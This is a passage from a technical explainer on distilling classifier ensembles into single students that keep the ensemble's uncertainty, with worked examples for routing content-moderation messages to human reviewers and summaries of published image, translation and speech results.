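The ensemble's five predictions for the ambiguous insult range from 0.45 to 0.55. Their variance is 0.00116, which gives a concentration of about 215, with both parameters near 107. The five predictions for the coded slang range from 0.05 to 0.95. Their variance is 0.162, which gives a concentration of about 0.54, with both parameters near 0.27. The student's mean is 0.50 for both messages, but the concentrations differ by a factor of about 400. The student's knowledge uncertainty is 0.003 bits for the insult, the same as the ensemble's, and 0.60 bits for the slang, compared with 0.57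 for the ensemble.

Matching the mean and variance illustrates the fit, but the likelihood loss can lead to a different one because it depends on the members' predictions only through the averages of ln pₘ and ln(1 − pₘ). For the insult, the best concentration is still about 215. For the slang, it is about 1.04, nearly twice the value from matching the mean and variance, and knowledge uncertainty falls to 0.43 bits. A perfectly trained student would therefore understate the ensemble's disagreement on this message by about a quarter.

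A student can also overestimate the ensemble's uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues found that students trained on photographs gave consistently higher uncertainty than the ensemble on unfamiliar images. They attribute this to the members' predictions not following a Dirichlet distribution. The likelihood loss heavily penalizes a student for putting almost no density where a member's prediction lies, so the student widens its distribution to cover outlying predictions and also puts density where there are none. A Beta distribution has similar limits. It can concentrate density near both 0 and 1, but it can't describe three members near 0.2 and two near 0.6 without also putting density in the gap between them.

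Five predictions are also a small sample. Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M when they estimate a variance from few observations, which would change the concentrations here from 215 to 171 and from 0.54 to 0.23. A network smooths out some of this noise because it learns from many similar messages at once. In the overlooked threat, all five members gave exactly 0.02, so the likelihood has no best concentration, because a narrower peak at 0.02 is always better. Separately trained networks rarely agree exactly, but near-perfect agreement still pushes the student towards extreme certainty, which is wrong in this case.

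### Why training stalls when predictions are extreme

Most of the members' predictions on their training data are close to 0 or 1. If a new student's outputs are all near zero, every parameter is near 1 and the student spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible predictions. With ten classes, it gives a probability of only 0.02⁹, or about 5 in 10¹⁶, to a given class having a probability above 0.98. Most of the members' predictions lie in that region, and Malinin and colleagues note that optimisation is particularly difficult when the two distributions overlap so little.

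They address this with temperature annealing. At the start of training, they divide every ensemble member's logits by a temperature of 10, which moves the predictions towards the middle and closer together. They divide the student's outputs by the same temperature before taking exponentials. For the coded slang, the members' predictions become 0.43, 0.43, 0.50, 0.57 and 0.57, and the matching concentration is about 58. As the temperature falls to 1, the predictions return to their original values and the matching concentration falls to 0.54. The student therefore learns roughly where the predictions lie before it has to learn how far apart they are.

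For the ten-class image set, the network trained for 30 passes through the data at a temperature of 10, 30 as the temperature fell steadily to 1, and 30 more at 1. Malinin and colleagues report that distribution distillation needed temperature scaling on all three of their image datasets, although they did not test the schedule extensively. Mean distillation did not need annealing and was less accurate with it.

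A two-class student starts in a better position than one with many classes. With both parameters at 1, it puts 2% of its probability above 0.98 and another 2% below 0.02. Annealing may still help, but the published evidence that it is needed comes from tasks with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

The logarithms in the loss cause a separate problem. If a member's probability rounds to 0, its logarithm is minus infinity and the loss is undefined. Malinin and colleagues avoid this by mixing one part in 10,000 of the uniform distribution into each prediction, which turns a 0 into 0.00005 when there are two classes. The loss is still sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Suppose one member gives an ordinary message a harm probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001. Both would let the message through under the cost rule with a threshold of 0.025, yet their logarithms differ by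 4.6. Most traffic on a moderation system is probably like this, so much of a student's training may go toward distinctions that never change a decision.

### Many classes and proxy targets

When the number of classes is large, the same sensitivity stops training altogether. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, trace the failure to the gradients, which determine how far each training step moves each output. For ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the output for class k is the student's probability for that class minus the target probability. For the Dirichlet likelihood it is

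αₖ × (ψ(αₖ) − ψ(c) − average of ln πₖ),

where πₖ is a member's probability for class k and c is again the concentration, the sum of all the parameters. The average of ln πₖ is a large negative number for every class that the members consider unlikely, so each of these classes produces a large gradient.

They analyse a new student with every parameter at 1 and a target that puts 0.9999 of the probability on one class and divides the rest equally among the others. Putting these values into their formulas gives the following gradients, where a negative gradient pushes an output up and a positive one pushes it down.

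| Loss | Classes | Likely class | Each unlikely class | Unlikely classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Dirichlet likelihood | 1,000 | −7.5 | 8.6 | 8,600 |
| Dirichlet likelihood | 2 | −1.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Reverse KL to a proxy target | 1,000 | −164,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

Cross-entropy gives the likely class as much weight as the other 999 combined, whereas the Dirichlet likelihood gives those 999 together more than a thousand times the weight of the likely class. The student is therefore trained mostly to match the exact probabilities of unimportant classes, and on complex tasks this keeps it from learning anything else. Ryabinin and colleagues could not get the likelihood loss to begin to converge on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, or on an English-German translation task where the model chooses among 40,000 word pieces.

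Their repair replaces the sample of predictions with a single Dirichlet distribution, the proxy target, which summarises it. The target's mean is the ensemble's average π̂ₖ for each class. An approximate formula gives its concentration:

β̃₀ = (K − 1) / (2 Σₖ π̂ₖ (ln π̂ₖ − average of ln πₖ)).

The denominator grows as the members disagree more, so the concentration falls. The target parameter for class k is βₖ = π̂ₖ β̃₀ + 1. Ryabinin and colleagues deliberately ignore finer features of the sample, such as separate clusters of members. They want the student to match the ensemble's average prediction and to rank inputs by disagreement in about the same order as the ensemble.

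The student then minimises the KL divergence between its own Dirichlet distribution and the target. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters. The forward version, with the target first, penalises a student for missing any region where the target has density. It has the same trouble with unlikely classes as the likelihood, and training on it failed too. The reverse version, with the student first, penalises density where the target has little. Its gradient on the output for class k is

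αₖ × ((αₖ − βₖ) ψ′(αₖ) − (c − β₀) ψ′(c)),

where β₀ is the sum of the target's parameters and ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. The gradient depends on the gap between the student's parameters and the target's, and logarithms of tiny probabilities no longer enter it directly. In the table's example, where the target's concentration is 100,000, the pull on the likely class is about 1.6 times that of all the unlikely ones together. With this loss, students trained successfully on both tasks.

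A safety classifier that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" avoids the worst of this problem because each message has only one unlikely class, so gradients can't accumulate across hundreds of them. The same is true of a guard model built on a language model with a vocabulary of many thousands of words, provided the student learns only from the two label words. A guard model that also names one of a dozen harm categories has a milder version of the problem, and could give each category its own yes-or-no output with its own Beta distribution. Two-class students still have the other difficulties that Ryabinin and colleagues describe, which are the noise from having few predictions per input and the poor match between the members' predictions and the chosen family of distributions.

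For two classes, the proxy target also has a drawback. Ryabinin and colleagues add 1 to each parameter of both the target and the student to make the loss more stable. For the coded slang, the concentration formula gives 0.75, which corresponds to 0.52 bits of knowledge uncertainty, close to the ensemble's 0.57. Adding 1 to each parameter raises the concentration to 2.75 and lowers knowledge uncertainty to 0.22 bits. No two-class student whose parameters are both at least 1 can have more than 0.28 bits, the value for a flat distribution. Adding 1 also changes the average. If the ensemble's average is 0.02 and the formula gives a concentration of 10, the shifted parameters are 1.2 and 10.8, which give an average of 0.10. Under the cost rule from the earlier example, that message would go to a reviewer instead of passing. An operator can avoid both effects by calculating the average and the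 uncertainties from the student's parameters before adding 1.

### What the transfer set contains

The student learns about disagreement only from inputs on which the ensemble disagreed, whatever the loss function. Malinin and colleagues built their basic transfer set from the ensemble's training data, and they note that an ensemble's predictions are typically less diverse on those inputs than on new ones.

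Suppose the training set contains three messages with a rare code word, all labelled harmful. After training, all five ensemble members may give them a probability of 0.99. On a new message with the same word, the members may give anything from 0.2 to 0.9, because they learned to rely on different parts of the surrounding text. If the operator records predictions only on the training set, the student is trained on three cases of close agreement and learns a high concentration for the code word. It then matches the ensemble on the training messages but fails to predict the disagreement on new ones, which is what the deferral decision depends on.

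Malinin and colleagues showed the effect on an artificial two-dimensional dataset with three spiral arms, one for each class, and 1,000 training points per arm. The points became noisier towards the outer ends, so the classes overlapped there. The teacher ensemble had 100 small networks, each with a different random start. On test data, single networks misclassified 13.21% of points on average, and the ensemble misclassified 12.37%. The student trained by mean distillation misclassified 12.39% and the student trained by distribution distillation 12.47%, so both kept most of the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

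Maps of the uncertainties over the plane showed that the distribution student separated the two kinds correctly near the data, with high data uncertainty where the arms overlapped. But far from the data, there were large regions where its knowledge uncertainty was low when it should have been high. The transfer set contained no points in those regions, so the student had not been trained on what to output there.

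The researchers then sampled a thick ring of extra points around the spirals, recorded the ensemble's predictions on them and trained the student on both sets. Far from the data, the student's estimates of knowledge uncertainty were now much closer to what they intended, and its error rate hardly changed, at 12.50%. They didn't have to mark the extra points as unfamiliar, because the ensemble's disagreement already indicated this.

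The experiment gives convincing evidence of the cause, since only the transfer set changed. It gives weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because the uncertainties were compared by looking at maps. It also makes the remedy look more effective than it would be for text. On a plane, a ring around the data covers every direction in which an input can be unusual, but no collection of messages surrounds all ordinary text in that way. A moderation team could record the ensemble's predictions on recent unlabelled traffic, on other languages and on enciphered or misspelled text. It could also keep some labelled messages out of the ensemble's training and use them only for the transfer set, though this would slightly weaken the ensemble. Neither step covers code words that users invent later. For messages containing them, the student's concentration depends on how the network generalises, and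 the spiral maps show that it can generalise towards false certainty.

### Learning the spread from labels alone

Evidential deep learning is meant to avoid the work of training an ensemble, recording its predictions and assembling a broad transfer set. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, as the distribution student does, but it trains on ordinary labels without a teacher. Several papers argue that training this way cannot give a meaningful measure of knowledge uncertainty, and their arguments help show what an ensemble contributes.

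Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that labels are observed outcomes, which a learner can use to estimate a probability, but that estimating a distribution over probabilities would require observed probabilities, which labels don't provide. One common evidential loss averages the ordinary loss over the network's Beta distribution. For a harmful message, predicting a 0.5 probability of harm gives a loss of 0.69. A distribution with half its weight on 0.1 and half on 0.9 has the same mean, but its average loss is 1.20. Because the ordinary loss is convex, spreading the distribution around the same mean never lowers the average loss, so the best distribution is always an infinitely narrow peak. A network trained with this loss on 7 heads in 10 coin tosses should therefore report complete certainty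 that the probability of heads is 0.7, exactly as it would after 700,000 heads in a million tosses.

Another evidential loss compares only the distribution's mean with the label. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, show that this leaves the spread undetermined. A Beta distribution with both parameters at 1 has the same mean, and so the same loss, as one with both at 100. When the researchers repeated training on identical data, the learned spread could differ greatly between runs.

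Evidential methods usually add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, and a number λ sets its strength. The penalty stops the collapse, but λ then determines how uncertain the network appears. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the uncertainty of the best-fitting distribution on a scale from 0 to about 10. The tosses were equally informative in every case, but the uncertainty was 0 for a λ of 0.00001, 4.9 for 0.1 and 8.2 for 10.

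Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out exactly what a wide class of these methods learns. They also report errors in two of the earlier proofs by Bengs and colleagues, one of whose results they say no longer holds, but their own theorem supports a stronger version of the main complaint. For a two-class problem with true harm probability p and a flat starting distribution, the ideal network outputs a Beta distribution with parameters

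1 + p/λ and 1 + (1 − p)/λ.

The concentration does not depend on the number of training examples. With λ at 0.01, it is 102 for every message from the training distribution, whether the training set had ten thousand similar messages or three. With λ at 0.1, it is 12. The ambiguous insult and the coded slang would have the same target concentration, so the output could not distinguish them. This result describes a perfectly flexible network with unlimited data, and real networks fall short of that. But when Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes, accuracy rose with more data while average knowledge uncertainty stayed almost constant.

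These networks can still be good at spotting out-of-distribution inputs. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' resemblance to energy-based detectors, which learn to give familiar inputs a high score and others a low one. That might be enough for a system that only needs to flag strange messages, but it would mislead one that needs to measure how much evidence the training data provides about a message.

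### How far an ensemble answers the criticism

An ensemble supplies the missing observations, because each member contributes a probability. Bengs and colleagues say that a Dirichlet distribution could be fitted by maximum likelihood if a sample of probabilities were available, but that no such sample can exist for the true probability, which is a single fixed number for each message. The members' predictions are instead a sample of the results that a training procedure produces when its random choices vary. These results are a narrower target than the truth, but they exist independently of the student's loss. For the coded slang, the likelihood is highest at a concentration of 1.04, and there is no λ to choose.

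Training on the ensemble's predictions removes the incentive for false certainty. If the student narrows its distribution to a peak at 0.50, it gives almost no density to the members' predictions of 0.05 and 0.95, and its loss rises sharply. Bengs and his collaborators later presented a theoretical result that practically no loss can reward honest distributions over probabilities. Shen and colleagues reply that this result concerns losses computed from labels, while distillation compares the student's distribution directly with the ensemble's predictions. They recommend distillation as the best practice for networks with Dirichlet outputs, and in their image tests its advantage was clearest on the harder of two datasets.

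Shen and colleagues assume that, as the training data grow, the ensemble's members come to agree on familiar inputs and continue to disagree on others. Knowledge uncertainty has its intended meaning only if this holds. The overlooked threat violates the assumption because the members agree on a message that is unfamiliar to all of them. Distillation can't fix this, since even a perfect student reproduces their agreement.

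Jürgens and colleagues propose a standard for judging the ensemble itself. If a new network were trained on each of many fresh training sets of the same size, the spread of the networks' predictions on a message would show how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be sampled. They call this spread the reference distribution, and they could calculate it for an artificial two-class problem by drawing 100 training sets. Evidential networks with Beta outputs were far from matching it, especially in the half of the input range that contained no training data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude didn't help much.

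A standard deep ensemble does not measure this spread either, because its members share one training set, so their disagreement does not reflect how predictions would change with a different sample. Shen and colleagues come closer by training each member on a different random subset of the data and then distilling the group. The student's knowledge uncertainty behaved as it should when the amount of training data changed. But as with bagging, each member is trained on fewer examples of rare harms. Even the reference distribution measures only how much predictions vary, so it would not reveal a mistake that the labellers make consistently.

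Distillation therefore moves the arbitrary choices from λ to the ensemble and the transfer set. The number of members, their design and their training data all affect the disagreement that the student learns. The advantage is that an operator can check the student by running it and the ensemble on messages that neither was trained on and comparing their uncertainties case by case. This check isn't possible for an evidential network, which has no teacher.

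Even if a student passes this check, its uncertainty values mean little on their own. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that evidential measures support only relative statements, such as that one input is more uncertain than another. The student's values depend on the ensemble's design, which suggests similar caution here. Relative values are enough to choose which unusual messages reviewers should see first, but the cost rule needs a probability of harm, which the operator would still have to estimate from labelled messages.

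## Image experiments: how much of the ensemble's uncertainty the student keeps

The earliest comparisons of a distribution-distilled student with its teacher ensemble used small photographs. In 2019, Malinin and colleagues used three standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (50,000 in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (100,000 in 200 classes). For each dataset, they trained 100 VGG-16 networks from different random starts and distilled them into a single VGG-16 network. VGG-16 was no longer the most modern design, but it kept the experiment simple.

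Some students learned only from the ensemble's predictions on its own training images. Others also learned from its predictions on extra images, taken from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 students and from CIFAR-10 for the rest. Like the ring of extra points in the spiral experiment, these images had no labels marking them as unfamiliar. The results are averages over three students of each kind.

### Finding the classifier's own errors

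An uncertainty score can help pick out the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Malinin and colleagues measure how well it does this with the prediction rejection ratio. Suppose a person who never makes mistakes reviews cases from most to least uncertain, and we plot the remaining error rate against the share of cases reviewed. Reviewing in random order gives a straight line that reaches zero when the person has seen every case. A perfect score puts all the mistakes first, so the curve reaches zero much sooner. The ratio is the area between the random line and the actual curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve. It is 100% for a perfect score, 0% for one that is no better than random order, and negative if the classifier is more uncertain when it is right.

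In the earlier example, a classifier made 40 mistakes in 1,000 messages, 25 of them among the 100 most uncertain. If the mistakes are spread evenly within each group, the actual curve falls from 4% to 1.5% over the first tenth of the messages and then more slowly to zero. The two areas are 0.0105 and 0.0192, which gives a ratio of about 55%. Researchers can use the ratio to compare models of different accuracy because its baseline is each classifier's own error rate.

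On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 84.6% for a single network trained on labels, 84.8% for the mean-distilled student, 85.3% for the distribution-distilled student and 86.8% for the ensemble. The 0.5-point gap between the students is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap was 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on TinyImageNet, where the runs varied less. Learning the spread also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the distribution-distilled student misclassified 7.3% of images and the mean-distilled student 6.7%.

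These ratios rank images by the probability of the most likely class, a measure of total uncertainty that a mean-distilled student also provides. Ranking by knowledge uncertainty, the disagreement among ensemble members, would have been worse. Malinin and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most flagged cases are real mistakes at every threshold. For the CIFAR-100 ensemble it was 67.2% with top-class probability and 57.6% with knowledge uncertainty. Ranking by disagreement misses cases like the ambiguous insult, which all five members put near 0.50. The classifier will be wrong about half the time on such messages, but their knowledge uncertainty is almost zero.

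### Spotting unfamiliar images

The students differed much more in how well they detected out-of-distribution inputs. To test this, Malinin and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with images from a dataset the networks had never seen, such as LSUN, which contains photographs of scenes like bedrooms and restaurants. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results as percentages, so an AUROC of 50 is chance.

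| CIFAR-100 model | Error rate | Rejection ratio | Calibration error | AUROC against LSUN, total uncertainty | AUROC against LSUN, knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4 | 72.5 | 9.3 | 75.6 | – |
| Mean-distilled | 28.0 | 73.1 | 8.2 | 73.8 | – |
| Mean-distilled, extra images | 28.2 | 74.0 | 1.9 | 80.6 | – |
| Distribution-distilled | 27.9 | 73.7 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 83.8 |
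| Distribution-distilled, extra images | 28.0 | 74.0 | 5.6 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
| Ensemble | 26.3 | 75.0 | 1.2 | 82.4 | 88.4 |

Without extra images in the transfer set, the best AUROC was 83.8% for the distribution-distilled student, using knowledge uncertainty, and 73.8% for the mean-distilled student, using total uncertainty because it has no measure of knowledge uncertainty. On total uncertainty, the distribution-distilled student scored 80.6%. So 6.8 points of the ten-point gap come from its lower confidence in its average prediction on unfamiliar images, and the other 3.2 come from using the spread. The mean-distilled student also reached 80.6% on total uncertainty when its transfer set included the extra images.

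When distilled on the training data alone, the mean-distilled student detected LSUN images less well than a single network trained without an ensemble. Malinin and colleagues found that mean-distilled students matched the ensemble's uncertainty on familiar images but usually understated it on unfamiliar ones. An operator who distils only the average, using just the training data, might therefore gain accuracy but lose some ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

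The spread helped more on some datasets than on others. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble against LSUN, total and knowledge uncertainty did about equally well, at 94.5% and 94.4%. Malinin and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so nearly all the uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty. They expect the split to matter more where ambiguity is common, as it probably is in moderation. On TinyImageNet against LSUN, every model scored between 67% and 71%, and extra images did not help the distribution student.

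The design of the ensemble's members mattered too. Malinin and colleagues tested ensembles of Wide ResNets, a more accurate design, but report no students for them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar one, the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty had an AUROC of 81.8%, lower than the 83.9% that a single Wide ResNet achieved with total uncertainty. For VGG-16, the corresponding figures were 81.7% and 70.5%. If a better network already detects unfamiliar inputs, the ensemble's disagreement may add little, and so would distilling it. Although this result is in an appendix, it deserves more weight because an operator today would start from a strong model.

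A smaller ensemble might be enough. In a separate test of ensembles with 5, 20, 50 and 100 members, students distilled from 20 networks did better than students distilled from 5, but ensembles larger than 20 brought no clear further gain. Twenty is still more than the five to ten networks most teams train.

### Overstated uncertainty and the shape of the Dirichlet

Distribution distillation improved calibration, but it reached the ensemble's level only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 9.3% for a single network, 8.2% with mean distillation, 4.9% with distribution distillation and 1.2% for the ensemble. The corresponding errors on TinyImageNet were 18.3%, 14.8%, 7.2% and 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, the distribution-distilled student had an error of 1.0%, compared with 1.3% for the ensemble. Extra images lowered the mean-distilled student's error to 1.9% on CIFAR-100, but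 produced no comparable reduction on the other datasets.

Malinin and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining error comes from the poor fit of the Dirichlet distribution, which also inflates the student's uncertainty on unfamiliar images. In histograms of uncertainty, the student resembled the ensemble on familiar images, except for a longer tail of very uncertain cases. Extra training images further raised the student's total and data uncertainty on unfamiliar images.

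With more than two classes, the Dirichlet is also restrictive because a single concentration has to describe the disagreement about every class. Suppose half the members give an image probabilities of 0.93 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and the other half swap cat and dog. Matching the variance of the cat probability requires a concentration of about 0.29. But a Dirichlet with that concentration and the same average gives the truck probability a standard deviation of 0.12, even though it is 0.02 for every member. The student therefore has to either predict disagreement about trucks that doesn't exist or underestimate the disagreement about cats. A two-class safety classifier avoids this problem because the probability of "harmless" is one minus the probability of "harmful".

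The student's overstatement of uncertainty did not harm the detection of unfamiliar images, because it mostly pushed their scores further above those of familiar images. For example, an ensemble might assign 0.02 bits of knowledge uncertainty to a familiar message, 0.15 to a slightly odd one and 0.30 to a very odd one, while the student assigns them 0.03, 0.25 and 0.50. The order is the same, so a reviewer with time for one message gets the very odd one either way. But if the operator chose a threshold of 0.20 bits using the ensemble, the student sends two of the three messages to review instead of one.

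Setting the threshold from the student's own scores on recent traffic corrects this as long as the traffic stays similar. The inflation is greatest on unfamiliar inputs, so a sudden increase in them would still overfill the review queue more than it would with the ensemble.

Overstating total uncertainty also causes a problem for the cost rule. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, so with two classes, a student that overstates it must have an average closer to 0.5 than the ensemble's. Suppose the ensemble gives an unfamiliar but harmless message a score of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.04. With the earlier thresholds, the rule defers scores between 0.025 and 0.5, so the student's score would send the message to a reviewer unnecessarily. None of these experiments measured how often that would happen with two classes.

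### ImageNet and translation

In 2021, Ryabinin and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger tasks, using the proxy-target loss. On ImageNet, they distilled an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks. Accuracy was 75.9% for a single network, 77.0% for the mean-distilled student, 77.1% for the distribution student and 79.0% for the ensemble, so both students kept a little over a third of the ensemble's gain. Both students had a calibration error of 1.6% on ordinary images, lower than the ensemble's 2.3%. On artistic renditions of the same objects, calibration error rose to 15.8% for the mean-distilled student, 12.1% for the distribution student and 9.8% for the ensemble.

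For English-to-German translation, they distilled ten large Transformer networks. The distribution student translated about as well as the mean-distilled student, scoring 29.5 against 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The ensemble scored 30.1 and a single network 28.8. The table shows how well each model separated ordinary test inputs from several unfamiliar kinds, again as AUROC in percent.

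| Unfamiliar input | Single, total | Mean-distilled, total | Distribution-distilled, total | Distribution-distilled, knowledge | Ensemble, total | Ensemble, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of new classes | 50.7 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 61.2 |
| Corrupted images | 79.9 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 78.1 |
| Artistic renditions | 83.0 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 84.4 |
| English with shuffled words | 80.7 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 97.1 | 83.7 | 97.4 |
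| German sentences | 32.8 | 35.4 | 38.3 | 70.9 | 39.5 | 82.4 |
| French sentences | 27.1 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 60.1 | 25.0 | 73.6 |

The image results are less favourable to distribution distillation than the 2019 results. On corrupted images and artistic renditions, the mean-distilled student did slightly better than the distribution student on either measure, and knowledge uncertainty was the worse measure even for the ensemble. On images of new classes, knowledge uncertainty helped the ensemble, but the distribution student kept little of that ability and scored close to chance. Of these tests, new classes are the closest equivalent to a kind of harm missing from the training data, so this result is the most discouraging for a safety classifier.

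It is unclear where the student lost that ability. The proxy target, which summarises the ensemble before training begins, scored only 56.2% on new classes, which suggests that more than half of the loss came from summarising. But in an earlier version of the paper, which used a different measure of disagreement, the proxy scored as well as the ensemble and the student still scored only 53.2%.

In translation, by contrast, the spread made a large difference. The models were built to translate English, yet total uncertainty was usually lower for French sentences than for English ones (an AUROC below 50%). A review queue ordered by total uncertainty would have put the French sentences last. Knowledge uncertainty was usually higher for the French sentences, and the distribution student kept much of this effect, with AUROCs of 60.1% for French and 70.9% for German. The spread did not help find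 poor translations. In the earlier version of the paper, the rejection ratio was 35.6% for the mean-distilled student and 35.9% for the distribution student, compared with 36.0% for a single network and only 30.2% for the ensemble.

The distribution student did badly on a third task, speech recognition. It got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single network, and its mutual information was no better than chance at detecting any of the three kinds of unfamiliar recording. The ensemble's mutual information scored between 76.6% and 99.9% at the same detection task. Ryabinin and colleagues think the student needed more training, and they note that speech models make extremely confident predictions, which cause numerical problems for the proxy target. Safety classifiers might have similar problems because they score most of their traffic near zero.

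### Image results from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the difference between the two uses of uncertainty, at least for teacher ensembles. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive at detecting its own errors, but ensembles were clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 90.1% using the entropy-based measure of knowledge uncertainty, but only 79.9% using one that is zero whenever all members favour the same class. A moderation team that stored only each member's verdict, not its probability, would have to rely on something like the second measure.

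Hofman and colleagues also tested whether knowledge uncertainty helps choose which examples to label, the remaining argument for giving it part of the review budget. They started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 in each round. On one collection of tabular data, an ensemble that chose examples by knowledge uncertainty scored 0.783 on a normalised measure of learning speed. Choosing by total uncertainty scored 0.857, and a single network with randomly chosen examples scored highest, at 0.875. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble scored 0.843 with either measure, and they attribute most of its lead over a single network to its greater accuracy. These results weaken the case for reserving reviews for messages on which the ensemble's members disagree strongly, though they come from few datasets and the ranking of methods differed between them.

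Evidence on the students themselves is less encouraging. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, found, as earlier studies had, that a Dirichlet student performed worse than a group of small students that each imitate one member of the ensemble. They attribute this partly to unstable learning of the Dirichlet parameters. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a distribution-distilled student was worse than its ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. Both research teams were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the Dirichlet student carefully, but a negative result on network traffic in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) is consistent with their findings.

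A language experiment fits the 2019 finding that inflated values can still rank inputs well. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a Dirichlet student trained on Amazon reviews had an average total uncertainty of 0.13 on sentences from film reviews, compared with 0.05 for its teacher. The student separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for the teacher. The student was therefore not simply copying its teacher, and the paper suggests that the improvement is a side effect of early stopping or of regularisation by the Dirichlet.

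### From photographs to a review queue

The detection tests contain a much larger share of unfamiliar inputs than a moderation queue would. CIFAR-100 and LSUN each contributed 10,000 test images, so half of the mixture was unfamiliar. Suppose that 10,000 of ten million daily messages are of an unfamiliar kind, and that the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of the familiar ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distribution student would catch about 22% of the unfamiliar messages at its best AUROC of 86.5%. Reviewers would receive about 2,200 unfamiliar messages and 100,000 familiar ones. The mean-distilled student, with an AUROC of 73.8%, would catch about 8% of the unfamiliar messages, and the ensemble, with 88.4%, would catch about 26%. The distribution student's advantage over mean distillation would still be useful, but reviewers would spend most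 of their time on familiar messages.

An unfamiliar message also differs from an unfamiliar photograph in that it still has a correct class, harmful or harmless. A photograph of a restaurant has no correct class in CIFAR-100, so flagging it is always right. But a classifier may judge a message with a new code word correctly from the other words, so sending it to review because it is unusual may not improve the outcome.

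The rejection ratio comes closer to measuring deferral, but like the area under the risk-coverage curve, it averages over all review budgets, and here it counts every mistake equally. It also assumes the reviewer is always right. The strongest argument for using the spread in deferral was that it might identify the messages a person judges better than the classifier does. Testing that requires decisions from real reviewers, which none of these experiments collected.

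## Other kinds of student, for images and language models

Some of the Dirichlet student's errors come from the Dirichlet distribution, which allows only certain shapes and uses a single concentration to describe disagreement about every class. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several students with other outputs. These students differ in how much of the pattern in the ensemble members' predictions they keep, and in how much computation this takes.

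### One head per member

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, avoid choosing a distribution by having the student output a separate prediction for each ensemble member. Most of the student is a shared body. On top of it sits one head per member, a small set of final layers that produces its own prediction. For M members, the loss on one message is

L = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ qₘ),

where pₘ is member m's prediction and qₘ is the prediction of head m. Mean distillation compares the members' average with the student's only output. Here each head has its own target, so the differences between members remain part of the training signal.

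Five heads can represent any five predictions, including separate clusters that a Beta distribution would merge. The operator calculates knowledge uncertainty with the same formula as for the ensemble.

A student with one head first learns the ensemble's average. The researchers then copy that head once for each remaining member and train every copy on its own member's predictions. Without the first step, training sometimes failed to converge.

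On CIFAR-10, the teacher was an ensemble of 50 small networks, and each of the student's 50 heads was a copy of a network's last block of layers. The student used 13.3% of the ensemble's computation, or nearly seven times as much as a single network. Most of that came from the heads, since each extra one added about 12% of a single network's computation. A student with five heads would therefore need about 1.5 times the computation of one network, compared with five times for a five-member ensemble.

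The student with heads classified 89.9% of test images correctly, compared with 89.3% for mean distillation, 87.3% for a Dirichlet student and 92.3% for the ensemble. But it lost almost all of the disagreement among ensemble members. Average knowledge uncertainty on the test images was 0.1055 for the ensemble, 0.0280 for the Dirichlet student and 0.0074 for the student with heads. This is probably because the heads start as identical copies and then train on images where the members mostly agree, so training does little to make the heads differ.

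On altered inputs, which student matched the ensemble more closely depended on the dataset. For rotated handwritten digits, the average gap from the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty was 0.05 for the student with heads and 0.29 for the Dirichlet student. For shifted CIFAR-10 images, the Dirichlet student was closer, with a gap of 0.13 compared with 0.16 for the student with heads. Tran and colleagues found that larger heads helped on these images. These gaps measure how well the values match, but they don't show which student would put the right inputs at the top of a review queue.

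### A normal distribution over the logits

The student in Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, predicts a distribution over the members' logits. With two classes, a single logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is enough, and the student outputs its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the loss is

L = ln σ + (1/M) Σ (zₘ − μ)² / (2σ²).

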